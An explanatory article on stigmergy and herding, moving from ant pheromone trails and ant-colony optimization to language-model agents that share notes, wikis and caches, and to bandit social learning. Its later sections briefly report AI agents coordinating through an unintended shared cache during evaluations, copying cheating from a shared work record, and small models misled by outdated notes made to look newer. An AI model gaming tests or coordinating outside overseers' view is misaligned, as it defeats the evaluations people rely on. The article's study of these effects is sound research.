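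A simple rule reproduces this behavior. If A ants have already used the first branch and B ants the second, the next ant chooses the first with probability

P = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

Simulations matched the real ants best with k ≈ 20 and n ≈ 2. The rule leaves out evaporation. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes this omission as reasonable because a trial lasted only about an hour.

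The constant k works like 20 imaginary ants on each branch, so the first few real ants have little influence. The exponent n makes ants favor the stronger trail out of proportion to its lead. The table shows how an ant responds to a 60:40 split at different points in a trial.

| Ants so far | Split | Chance that the next ant takes the leading branch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 54% |
| 40 | 24 to 16 | 60% |
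| 100 | 60 to 40 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 600 to 400 | 69% |

Before about 40 ants have crossed, one branch's lead tends to shrink as a share of total traffic. After that it tends to grow, until nearly all the ants use the same branch. The exponent, n = 2, makes this possible. With n = 1, the rule would be a Pólya urn that starts with 20 balls of each color, and the first branch's final share would lie between about 35% and 65% in 95% of trials.

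Like the agreement on meaningless labels, this is herding rather than an information cascade. Ants with some knowledge of their own may rely on the trail just as much. Poissonnier, Winter and colleagues (2026) found in *Pheromone trail following is not modulated by previous visit to food location* that an earlier visit to the food did not change how readily workers of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, followed a trail.

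### A short branch, early and late

When the branches are equally long, it doesn't matter which one the ants choose. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) made one branch longer than the other. In most trials, nearly all the ants ended up on the shorter one.

The colony favors the short branch because ants finish it sooner. Suppose ten ants set out together, five on each branch, and the long branch is twice as long. The five on the short branch reach the food when the others are halfway. The first ant to turn back finds the scent of five ants at the end of the short branch and none at the end of the long one, so by the rule above it takes the short branch with probability 61%. If it does, its return trip adds more pheromone there. By the time the other five arrive, the short branch already has the stronger scent at that end. Ants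 on the short branch also complete more trips per hour. The amount of pheromone therefore carries information about length, which a count of choices would not if every choice took the same time.

This only works if both branches are available from the start. When Goss and colleagues opened the short branch half an hour after the long one, the colony mostly ignored it. The choice rule shows why. If 200 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the next ant takes the short branch with probability

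20² / (20² + 220²) = 0.8%

The short branch would still give faster trips, but too few ants try it for that advantage to build up. Pheromone evaporates too slowly to end this lock-in within the trial. Similarly, trail-laying ants that find weak sugar water first and stronger sugar water later tend to keep exploiting the weak source.

### From ants to an algorithm

Dorigo's first algorithm, Ant System, dates from the early 1990s. He tested it on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. An artificial ant is a small routine that builds one tour, and pheromone is a number τ stored for each link between two cities. All links start with the same amount. The program then repeats four steps:

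1. Each ant starts in a random city and keeps moving to cities it has not visited until it has a complete tour.
2. The program measures the length L of each tour.
3. The program reduces the pheromone on every link by a fraction ρ, the evaporation rate.
4. Each ant adds pheromone to the links in its tour, in an amount proportional to 1/L, so shorter tours leave more.

In the first step, an ant in city i moves to city j with probability

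pᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ^α ηᵢⱼ^β / Σₗ τᵢₗ^α ηᵢₗ^β

where the sum covers all the cities l that the ant could still visit, and η is 1 divided by the distance. The exponent α sets how strongly ants follow pheromone, and β sets how strongly they prefer nearby cities. Steps 3 and 4 together give the update

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ 1/L

where the sum covers the ants that used the link.

Suppose an ant can go to a city at distance 1 over a link with pheromone 1, or to a city at distance 2 over a link with pheromone 3. With α = 1 and β = 2, the scores are 1 and 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so the ant chooses the nearer city 57% of the time. If α rises to 2, the scores are 1 and 9 × ¼ = 2.25, so the ant chooses the farther city 69% of the time. The distance term is somewhat like a private signal because it does not come from other ants, although every ant in the same city sees the same distances.

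At α = 0, ants ignore one another's trails and choose by distance alone. Dorigo and Stützle note in *Ant Colony Optimization* that the algorithm then becomes a randomized greedy search, in which nearer cities are more likely to be chosen. Running it this way for the same number of tours would provide a comparison without shared traces.

Unlike the ants on the bridge, artificial ants remember which cities they have visited, and they usually deposit pheromone only after finishing a tour, when the program can calculate the tour's length. Some real ants similarly leave more pheromone on the way back from richer food.

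### The same bad start with two outcomes

A small example shows how much α matters. Two routes, of lengths 1 and 2, each start with pheromone 1. In every round, ten ants each choose a route, half of the existing pheromone evaporates (ρ = 0.5), and each ant deposits 1 divided by the length of its route. The choice rule has no distance term (β = 0).

In the first round, nine of the ten ants happen to take the long route. The pheromone becomes 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 on the short route and 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5 on the long one. The table shows the probability that an ant then takes the short route, assuming that each later round matches its expected outcome.

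| After round | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 1% |

With α = 1, the short route recovers from its bad start and passes 90% after eleven rounds, but with α = 2 it almost disappears.

To see why, let r be the pheromone on the short route divided by the pheromone on the long one. The expected number of ants on the short route is r^α times the expected number on the long one. Each ant on the short route deposits twice as much pheromone, so the ratio of new deposits is 2r^α. If this is larger than r, the short route's share of the pheromone grows.

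With α = 1, the new deposits have the ratio 2r, which is always larger than r, so the short route gains from any starting point. With α = 2, the ratio is 2r², which is larger than r only if r is above ½. After the bad start, r is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the ants' exaggerated preference for the stronger trail outweighs the double deposit. The new deposits have a ratio of only 0.18, so r falls further.

If two of the first ten ants had taken the short route instead of one, r would have been 0.56, and the short route would have been expected to win even with α = 2. After the actual start, r would rise back above ½ only if at least three of the next ten ants took the short route, which has about a 4% chance of happening.

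Such a bad start is rare at any single fork. If ten ants choose at random, the chance that at most one takes the short route is about 1%. But a large problem has many forks, and with 100 independent forks like this one, there is a 66% chance that at least one starts this badly.

Following trails too weakly also causes problems. In *Stigmergic optimal transport*, Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026) simulated agents that walk between two points, lay a trail and steer along it with some random error. When the pull of the trail was weak relative to the error, agents wandered and no firm trail formed. When the pull was too strong, they reinforced detours before finding anything better. When the two were roughly balanced, curved trails straightened over repeated trips. But the agents also had a steering correction calculated to shorten their travel time, so the simulation doesn't show that trail following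 alone would straighten a path.

### Evaporation can help or hurt

Dorigo and Stützle describe evaporation as a useful form of forgetting, because it weakens old trails and leaves room for new ones. In the example, though, evaporation halves the pheromone on both routes, so the ratio r stays the same and evaporation alone cannot shift the ants to the short route. The threshold at α = 2 is also the same at every evaporation rate.

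Evaporation does change how fast new evidence replaces old. With α = 1 and no evaporation, the short route still recovers from the bad start, but it takes more than 200 rounds to reach 90% instead of eleven. Old deposits never fade, so each new round is a smaller part of the total, as in the song markets.

With α = 2, faster evaporation makes the outcome worse. The few ants on the short route cannot replace its pheromone as quickly as it evaporates, so the colony loses the trail to the better route.

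Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, measured this trade-off on problems with 100 and 198 cities by varying the evaporation rate from 1% to 30% per round. Fast evaporation gave better tours early in a run because the search concentrated sooner, but slow evaporation did better with more time because the ants explored for longer.

### Stagnation and the best ant

Stagnation is an extreme form of lock-in in which all the ants keep building the same tour and can no longer find a better one. It happens when, at each city, one link has far more pheromone than the others.

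Some improvements to Ant System made stagnation more likely. In the original version, every ant deposits pheromone, so deposits from many mediocre tours make the levels on different links more similar. One early change gave a large extra deposit to the best tour found so far. This improved results, but when the extra deposit was too large, the search settled early on a poor tour. MAX–MIN Ant System lets only one ant per round deposit pheromone.

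Rewarding the best tour helps only if better tours tend to resemble it. Stützle and Hoos checked this on six problems by generating, for each, 2,500 different tours that no small change would improve. They correlated each tour's length with the number of links by which it differed from the nearest optimal tour. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, so shorter tours tended to be closer to an optimal one. For some randomly generated problems about where to place a set of facilities, the corresponding correlation was only about 0.02. A good solution to such a problem gives almost no indication of where to find a better one, and Stützle and Hoos expected ant algorithms to do poorly there.

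The search also depends on whether the ant chosen as best is the best of the current round or the best since the start of the run. The best tour of the round keeps changing, so different links get reinforced. The best tour since the start may stay the same for a long time, and reinforcing it every round can trap the search around it.

### Upper and lower limits

To prevent stagnation, Stützle and Hoos keep the pheromone on every link between two limits. The upper limit follows from the update rule. If the best tour has length L and receives 1/L in every round, the pheromone on its links rises until evaporation removes as much as the ant adds:

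τ_max = 1 / (ρL)

The lower limit keeps every link available. Stützle and Hoos set it by choosing how often an ant should rebuild the best tour exactly, once the links of that tour have reached the upper limit and all others have fallen to the lower one. Suppose there are 100 cities and this probability is to be 5%. An ant then has to choose the best tour's next link 100 times in a row, so each choice must succeed with probability 0.05^(1/100) = 97%. On average, an ant has about 50 cities to choose from, one at the upper limit and 49 at the lower. If distances play no role and α = 1, this gives

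τ_min = τ_max × 0.03 / (49 × 0.97) ≈ τ_max / 1,600

The typical ant then departs from the best tour about three times, so the colony keeps most of what it has learned while still testing small variations.

These limits depend on α, as the two-route example suggests. *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization* (Matthews, 2008) reports that stagnation still occurs with the recommended limits when α is above 1. With α = 2, a pheromone ratio of 1 to 1,600 is squared to about 1 to 2.6 million when ants choose, so an ant would depart from the best tour only about once in 500 tours. To keep the 5% figure, the lower limit would have to be about one-fortieth of the upper one.

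Stützle and Hoos tested the lower limit and the choice of ant separately, with α = 1. The table shows how much longer the tours were, on average over 25 runs, than the shortest possible tour.

| Cities | Best of round, with limit | Best of round, no limit | Best since start, with limit | Best since start, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.75% | 1.89% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.64% | 2.50% |
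| 198 | 1.09% | 1.70% | 2.26% | 4.40% |
| 318 | 0.75% | 1.43% | 2.08% | 6.02% |

Results were worst on every problem when the algorithm always rewarded the best tour found since the start and set no lower limit on pheromone. Changing either choice alone removed much of the error, and both changes helped more on the larger problems.

The initial amount of pheromone also matters. In MAX–MIN Ant System, all links start at the upper limit. With 2% evaporation, links outside the first rewarded tour lose only 2% of their pheromone in the first round, so one early success has little influence. The constant k has a similar effect for real ants. If links start at the lower limit instead, a single deposit can make a link more than six times as strong as its rivals. On the 318-city problem, the low start raised the average error from 0.75% to 1.68%.

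Another way to prevent a single tour from dominating is to make used links less attractive. In Ant Colony System, another successor to Ant System, each ant removes a little pheromone from every link it crosses, so ants later in the same round are more likely to try other links. Agents can also learn from traces where others already are. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained simulated robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel. The robots left fading digital marks that recorded where they had been and what they were doing. Groups of up to eight robots learned to divide the work unequally, which reduced congestion. The training also introduced robots gradually, so the marks may not fully explain this result.

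### Restarts

Even with limits, a colony may spend a long time varying one good tour while a much better one lies elsewhere. A partial restart raises each link toward the upper limit:

τ ← τ + δ(τ_max − τ)

With δ = 0.5, every link's pheromone level moves halfway, which narrows the differences between links but preserves their order. With δ = 1, all links become equal, erasing everything the colony has learned.

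Stützle and Hoos tested full restarts on eight problems with 198 to 1,577 cities. A separate procedure also improved each ant's tour by exchanging links. The program restarted when the trails on nearly all links outside the best tour were close to the lower limit and 50 rounds had passed without improvement. One version also set the old best tour aside for a while, since rewarding it immediately could lead the ants back to it. Teams of AI research agents can discard part of their history for a similar reason.

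On the 318-city problem, the version that set the old tour aside found the shortest tour in all 25 runs, while runs without restarts produced tours that were 0.08% too long on average. It also had the best average on four of the five problems with more than 500 cities, but on the largest its average was 0.25% above the shortest tour, compared with 0.10% without restarts. A restart takes time, and on a big problem that time may be better used to improve the current tour.

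A gentler approach is to shift from exploration to exploitation gradually during a run. For these larger problems, Stützle and Hoos rewarded only the best tour of each round for the first 25 rounds. After that they rewarded the best tour since the start more and more often, and after round 250 they rewarded it every time.

These changes made a large difference even when each algorithm built the same number of tours. On the 198-city problem, without link exchanges, Ant System's tours averaged 5.8% longer than the shortest tour. The extra deposit for the best tour reduced this to 2.7%, and MAX–MIN Ant System reached 1.2%. All three algorithms shared pheromone, so the comparison shows that the rules for sharing matter, but it doesn't measure the benefit of sharing itself.

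### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Several proofs show that ant algorithms eventually succeed. *A short convergence proof for a class of ant colony optimization algorithms* (Stützle and Dorigo, 2002) proves that the probability of finding an optimal solution at least once approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

This is because the lower limit keeps some pheromone on every link, so an ant always has some chance of building any given tour, including the best one. If this chance is at least c in every round, the probability of missing the best tour for t rounds is at most (1 − c)ᵗ, which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

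But c can be extremely small. In the 100-city example, an ant picks a particular link outside the current best tour with a probability of about 0.06%. If the optimal tour required 20 such choices, a single ant would build it directly less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. In practice, the colony has to reach the optimal tour through a series of intermediate tours, each good enough to earn a deposit, and the proof does not guarantee that such a series exists. Choosing tours completely at random would also find the optimal one eventually.

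Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle note that these convergence results don't predict how quickly an algorithm will find an optimal solution. The proofs rule out permanent lock-in under the stated conditions, but a colony can still be stuck for an impractically long time.

### What a plain count lacks

In ant algorithms, the size of a deposit depends on the outcome, and old deposits decay. A plain record of choices, such as a download count, has neither feature. The table shows what each feature contributes in the two-route example, starting from the same bad first round with α = 1.

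| Deposit | Evaporation | What happens to the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1/length | 50% per round | Passes 90% after 11 rounds |
| 1/length | None | Passes 90% after more than 200 rounds |
| Same for both routes | 50% per round | Starts at 14%; disappears in 86% of runs |
| Same for both routes | None | Starts at 17%; settles at a random share, 17% on average |

The last row is a plain count, which, like the Pólya urn, has no tendency to correct itself.

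Decay without outcomes, in the third row, is worse in one respect, because one route eventually loses all its pheromone. Recent choices always make up much of the total, so random swings never die down. With a 14% share, the short route has only a 14% chance of being the one that keeps its pheromone. Making a download count expire after a week would therefore replace older chance differences with newer ones, but would not by itself favor better options.

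When deposits depend on outcomes but don't decay, as in the second row, they lead to the right answer slowly. Decay matters more when the best option can change. A route through a data network may be fast in the morning and congested at noon, so old deposits would mislead ants even if they were accurate at first.

The advantage of outcome-based deposits also depends on how strongly agents follow the trail. At α = 2, the colony in the example locked into the long route even though every deposit correctly reflected the length of the route taken. The Argentine ants also stayed on the long branch when the short one opened late, because an option receives no deposits until an agent tries it.

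## Language-model agents that share a writable store

Language models can leave one another written notes, which may contain an exact result, a reason or an instruction, whereas an ant on a strong trail can detect that many ants went that way but not why. In late 2026, Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether agents would use such notes when nobody had told them that other agents existed.

### Two halves of one calculation

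In each group, four agents, all copies of one model, shared a small store. An agent could list entry names, read an entry or save one. The prompt described the store as a place for intermediate work and never mentioned other agents. Entries did not show which agent wrote them.

Two of the four agents held halves of one problem. In one group, agent 0 had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and agent 2 had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither was given the other's six-digit number. The other two agents had separate problems they could solve alone.

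All four agents listed the store first and found it empty. Agent 0 then saved 34 as C_B, and agent 2 saved 39 as C_A. Each listed the store again, read the result it was missing and submitted 1,326, the correct answer. The exchange took less than three minutes. The other two agents both saved their results as "eighth_term", so the second result overwrote the first. Agent 1 found 77 where it had saved 52, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.

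Agent 1 could catch the error because it had done the calculation itself, but agent 0 had no way to check C_A. If agent 2 had saved 38 by mistake, agent 0 would presumably have answered 1,292. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not plant such errors, so their experiment measures whether agents use one another's notes but not whether they can tell good notes from bad.

### Models differed in whether they wrote

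A group counted as coordinating if any agent read an entry whose current value came from another agent. The table gives percentages of valid groups, of which there were usually about 50 per model. The last column comes from a replication with the same prompts.

| Model | A paired agent wrote | Coordinated | Both paired agents correct | Coordinated, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
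| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% | 68% | No estimate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 92% | 31% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69% | 53% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Coordination did not rise with a model's rank in its company's lineup. OpenAI's smallest model coordinated in most groups, while Google's Pro model never did.

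The models at the bottom of the table were able to use a note. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved the problem in all 50 groups and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48. In the ordinary condition, these models' agents usually looked in the store and found nothing, because their partners had written nothing. Across both versions of the experiment, a listing showed an agent someone else's entry in 501 groups, and a read followed in 493 of them.

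### What the controls rule out

When each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 groups to none, and from 47 to none in the replication. Only the sharing had changed, so the prompt and the habit of taking notes cannot explain the successes. Agreement between copies of the same model cannot explain them either, because copies that produce similar outputs still don't have each other's numbers. Removing the store entirely had the same effect on GPT-5 nano, which went from 15 successes in 49 groups to none.

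The experiment shows only that useful information passed through the store. It doesn't test whether sharing works better than independent work with the same total resources, because a lone agent can't solve the problem at all.

The agents probably didn't mean to send messages. GPT-6 Astra's paired agents wrote to the store in all 50 groups whether it was shared or private, as agents keeping notes for themselves would. A search of the recorded reasoning of 381 paired agents that had read another agent's entry also found only 21 that mentioned another party. One of them, a Claude Haiku agent, expected its missing half to be "in the cache from another worker".

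A small change to agents' instructions can determine whether a shared store works as a channel between them. The prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed those words, coordination in GPT-6 Astra groups fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both the original experiment and the replication. Agents always looked in the store at their first step, when it was still empty, and their partner usually wrote one step later. With the instruction, at least 97 of 100 paired agents looked again after that; without it, none did. Agents without the instruction also wrote less often, in about half of the groups.

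### A replication with different prompts

A second researcher from the same university group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. With the original prompts, most results were close to those of the first experiment, but GPT-5.4 mini coordinated about half as often. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 groups because it put several commands in one reply, which the program rejected.

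With the second researcher's own prompts, coordination was much lower. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 41 of 50 groups but solved the problem in only 13. Some of the other drops had technical causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no valid groups because it often wrote a sentence before its command, which this version of the program didn't accept. GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 groups, but in 15 of them agents had only reread a name they had used themselves, such as "temp", after another agent had overwritten the entry.

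The original tasks also made coordination easier by naming both halves. Agents with no prior contact therefore chose the same names for entries, and about two-thirds of the cross-agent reads in the original experiment used a name from the task. Groups that mix different models might do worse, but the researchers didn't test any.

### Why a mark needs a reader

The number 39 helped agent 0 only because the agent knew what C_A meant and how to use it. Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied much simpler agents that may lack this ability. In the main comparison, seven simulated agents searched for food on a 15-by-15 grid for 100 steps. Agents with memory stored the places where they had found food, danger, other agents or unexplored ground. Agents with traces could leave fading marks of the same four kinds. The score combined the food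 collected per agent, the area explored and the number of coordination events, with most of the weight on food. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

| Agents had | Score | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1,654.11 | 110.2 |
| Memory only | 1,563.87 | 104.2 |
| Neither, moving at random | 1,116.58 | 74.4 |
| Neither, using what they could sense nearby | 927.23 | 61.7 |
| Traces only | 910.18 | 60.6 |

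Agents with memory alone scored 68.7% higher than agents with neither memory nor traces. Traces alone gave no benefit. Adding traces to memory raised the score by about 6%, but scores varied so much between runs that a difference of this size could be chance.

Khushiyant argues that traces-only agents did worse than random movement because agents without memory misread traces, for example by following an old food mark to an empty cell. But agents with neither memory nor traces also did worse than random movement, and they had no marks to misread. The result also depends on the simulation's design, in which a trace mainly strengthens what an agent already remembers about a place and so has little effect on an agent that remembers nothing.

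Real ants show that a reader doesn't need a memory to use a mark. An ant follows pheromone because it has an inborn response to the scent, and that response suits what the scent usually indicates. A mark can't guide a reader that lacks a suitable response. Language models can respond to many kinds of marks because they can read an unfamiliar note and work out what it is for. But GPT-5 nano called some entries "temp", and even a capable reader can't tell what such a name refers to.

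Agents that used only traces outscored agents with memory in crowded simulations. With 625 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, traces-only agents scored 103.64 and agents with memory scored 77.11. But the traces-only agents collected 13% less food than the agents with memory, so their advantage came from the other parts of the score.

### Traces that nobody designed

Agents can also leave traces in places that nobody set up for that purpose. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations coordinated through a cache they happened to share.

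In March 2026, Anthropic described a less direct case from BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for obscure facts. Some shopping sites automatically turn every search query into a permanent page, even if they sell nothing that matches. When one agent searched for an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post, from October 2006, about an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*, one of these sites created a page with most of that query in its address. A later agent that finds such a page can see how an earlier agent understood the question, even if the page doesn't contain the answer.

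A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, argues that this is stigmergy, because each agent's search changes the web that later agents search. It also suggests that the pages could become focal points, where agents meet because each is likely to look there. Agents with the same question tend to write similar queries, so their pages would cluster around a few phrases that later agents are also likely to try.

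Nobody has shown that agents converged on these pages. According to the post, Anthropic's account lacks the detail needed to tell whether agents that found the pages settled on the same searches faster. Copies of one model might write similar queries anyway, so a test would need a comparison group of agents without access to the pages.

Better evidence of copying comes from a small public wiki that thousands of OpenAI agents used in May and June 2026 to pass on notes about a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared what each agent wrote with what it could have seen beforehand. A page that received 20 of the wiki's last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among the recently edited pages. Recent activity mattered much more than the number of agents that had already written on a page.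 Newcomers also built their usernames from parts of recent names. If six of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new names did too.

Agents copied wording in much the same way. If a share ρ of the earlier uses on a page had form A, the next agent wrote form A with probability

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and μ_B is the reverse. This is the formula for the song counts, with μ_A + μ_B as the weight w on an agent's own preference. On average, w was 0.28 for habits such as writing 1,234 or 1234, but only 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki, such as R4 or #4 for the fourth round of the test. By the earlier calculation, halving an accidental lead would take about 12 times as many uses for the habits and more than 2,000 times as many for the invented terms. Whoever used an invented term first on a page largely decided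 what later agents would write there.

The data don't record what the agents read, and pages about different tasks may differ for other reasons. Copying also doesn't imply success, and in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) found no robust link between coordination on the wiki and the progress agents reported.

### What text adds

Heylighen's classification, as Paredes García summarizes it, separates quantitative traces from qualitative ones. Pheromone is mainly quantitative, since more of it attracts more ants. The entry "C_A = 39" is qualitative because its content determines what a reader does, and writing it ten times adds nothing.

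Text can direct agents to different tasks as well as to the same one. In the compiler project that Carlini described, Anthropic's agents claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. A chemical trail to that task would have attracted more workers, but here, if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another.

A note can give reasons, which a reader can check. It can also give instructions, which a reader may simply follow even when they are bad, as happens when agents copy cheating from a shared work record. If a note names its author and sources, a reader can better judge whether notes that agree are independent. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) built artificial sets of agent notes in which some repeated claims were independent findings and others were copies or out of date. When a system permanently stored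 any claim that appeared often enough, 59.7% of what it stored was false or misleading. A policy that traced claims to their sources and looked for counterevidence reduced this to 4.0%, but it sent 15% of the claims to a person for review. Real notes were harder to sort. Human reviewers judged 133 candidate memories from coding agents and found none safe to store automatically.

### What text usually lacks

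Text usually doesn't fade as pheromone does. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen models with an outdated note and a current record that contradicted it. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the note when it was plain, but always followed it when it was made to look newer than the record and more plausible. Dates on notes therefore help only if they are right. The study did not include frontier models, which may be harder to mislead.

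A designer can make the text in a shared store decay. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) let groups of three agents send messages and write to a shared store in which old text gradually turned to gibberish and disappeared after about 16 rounds. The agents remembered nothing between rounds, so they kept summarizing and rewriting old notes, and some invented names and phrases outlasted the text in which they first appeared. Such decay removes whatever agents stop repeating, whether it is true or false. The agents had no task on which anyone could score them.

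Text traces also usually don't reflect how well a method worked. An artificial ant leaves less pheromone after a long tour, but a note recommending a bad method looks just like one recommending a good method. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tied traces to their results for agents that jointly edited a meeting schedule. A program scored each part of the schedule for problems such as double bookings, and accepted only edits that improved the score. These agents solved 48.5% of the problems, while agents that discussed the schedule in conversation solved 11.1%. The conversing agents had no such score for choosing between proposals, so the scoring may explain more of the gap than the shared schedule does. Rodriguez also made improvements lose value over time, so that agents would return to parts that seemed finished.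 Agents solved 96.7% of problems with this decay and 86.7% without it, but with only 30 trials the difference could be chance.

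## Copying peers instead of searching: bandit games and shared skill files

A shared note saves work only if some agent has already done that work. When agents earn rewards individually, each may prefer to let the others search and then copy what they find. Researchers study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a game modeled on a slot machine with several arms. Each arm has its own average payoff, which the players don't know. Payoffs vary from one pull to the next, so a single pull reveals little about that average. Players have to balance exploration (trying other arms) against exploitation (pulling the arm that seems best so far), because exploring usually means earning less for a while.

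### How a group can abandon the best arm

In the urn game, agents choose wrongly because they can't see the balls the others drew. In the game studied in *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023), agents see every earlier choice and payoff. They arrive one at a time, pull one of two arms and leave. An agent that cares only about its own payoff pulls the arm with the higher average payoff so far, which computer scientists call the greedy choice.

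Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 unit 70% of the time, arm B gives the same reward 60% of the time, and the agents start with one earlier result for each arm. With probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, A's earlier result is 0 and B's is 1. A's average is then 0, while B's average stays above 0 because it always includes that first success. Every later agent therefore pulls B, the worse arm. They can all see that A has been tried only once, but an agent that makes a single choice has no reason to give up expected reward to test A again.

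More starting data helps only slowly. If the group begins with N results for each arm and the arms are close in quality, the chance that nobody ever pulls the better arm is at least a constant divided by √N, so halving this lower bound takes four times as many results.

Optimism helps more. Suppose agents add a bonus of √(η/n) to the average of an arm with n results, where η measures how optimistic they are. With η = 1, an arm that has failed once scores 0 + 1 = 1, so agents try it again. If A fails its first three tries, its score falls to 0.58, and agents drop it if B's average stays near 0.6. Three such failures have only a 2.7% chance of happening, but Banihashem and colleagues proved that some risk remains for any fixed η, however many agents follow.

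A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, in which the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of pulls, so agents eventually return to every neglected arm. A small share of agents this optimistic can help the whole group, because all the agents see the results of the optimists' trials.

An agent that makes several choices has a reason to start with the less promising arm, because a success would improve its later choices. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies this case by giving each agent a short series of pulls before the next agent takes over. After enough early failures on one arm, though, even a perfect series of successes within one agent's turn could not make it look better than the other, so no agent starts testing it. The paper proves that this can happen for any fixed number of pulls per agent,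 provided that each pull has a small cost. The proof gives only a lower bound on how often it happens, and that bound shrinks quickly as turns get longer.

### Language models that commit to one peer

Language models can make the same mistake even when they have many chances to explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent handed each arithmetic question to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In each of 50 rounds, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 still tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds, and in some of the 30 runs they stayed with the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two.

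In a further test, one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The Qwen agent ended up favoring the worse peer in half of the runs, as would be expected if it had picked a peer at random and never switched. This share fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a separate program calculated the UCB scores. The model could evidently use the scores but not reliably calculate them.

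Only one agent made choices in this experiment, so there was no herding. But agents that commit this early would leave their peers few results to read about other options.

### Rogers's paradox

Even when some agents search, copying may leave the group no better off. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps find the right behavior by searching, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

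Suppose the right behavior is worth 10 and finding it costs 3, so a searcher earns 7. Copying is free, but a copied behavior may be out of date, in which case it is worth 0 on average. If the environment has a 10% chance of being reset in each generation and a share p of the population copies, Rogers's formula gives a copier's average payoff as

10 × 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

A rare copier earns 9, because almost everyone it might copy has just searched. When half the population copies, copiers earn 8.2. Copying spreads as long as copiers earn more than searchers, who earn 7. The spread stops when 74% of the population copies, because a copied behavior is then current only 70% of the time and copiers earn 7 too. At that point, everyone earns what they would have earned without copying, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

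The group would average about 7.6 if only half its members copied, but a searcher could then gain by becoming a copier. A more stable environment doesn't raise earnings in the long run. If the chance of a reset is 2%, copying spreads to 95% of the population and everyone still earns 7.

*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* attributes Rogers's paradox to information cascades. In Rogers's own model, though, the paradox arises because copiers' information is out of date, and they have no private signals to ignore. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (2017) finds the same paradox in a bandit whose payoffs change over time.

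The result depends on each animal being either a searcher or a copier for life. Suppose instead that everyone copies first, checks the copied behavior without losing any payoff, and searches only if it is wrong. A reset leaves the right behavior unchanged half the time, so only 5% of copies need correcting, and the average payoff rises to 9.85. For an AI agent, checking usually uses tokens, so the real gain would be smaller.

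### A tournament that copiers won

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a bandit with 100 arms whose payoffs changed over time, and received 104 entries. In each round, an agent made one of three moves. Innovate revealed the payoff of a new arm, Observe revealed, with some error, an arm that another agent was pulling, and Exploit pulled a known arm and was the only move that earned a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce, so successful strategies spread.

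The organizers had not expected heavy copying to do so well. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely through Observe. When the organizers changed it to learn only through Innovate, it came last among the finalists.

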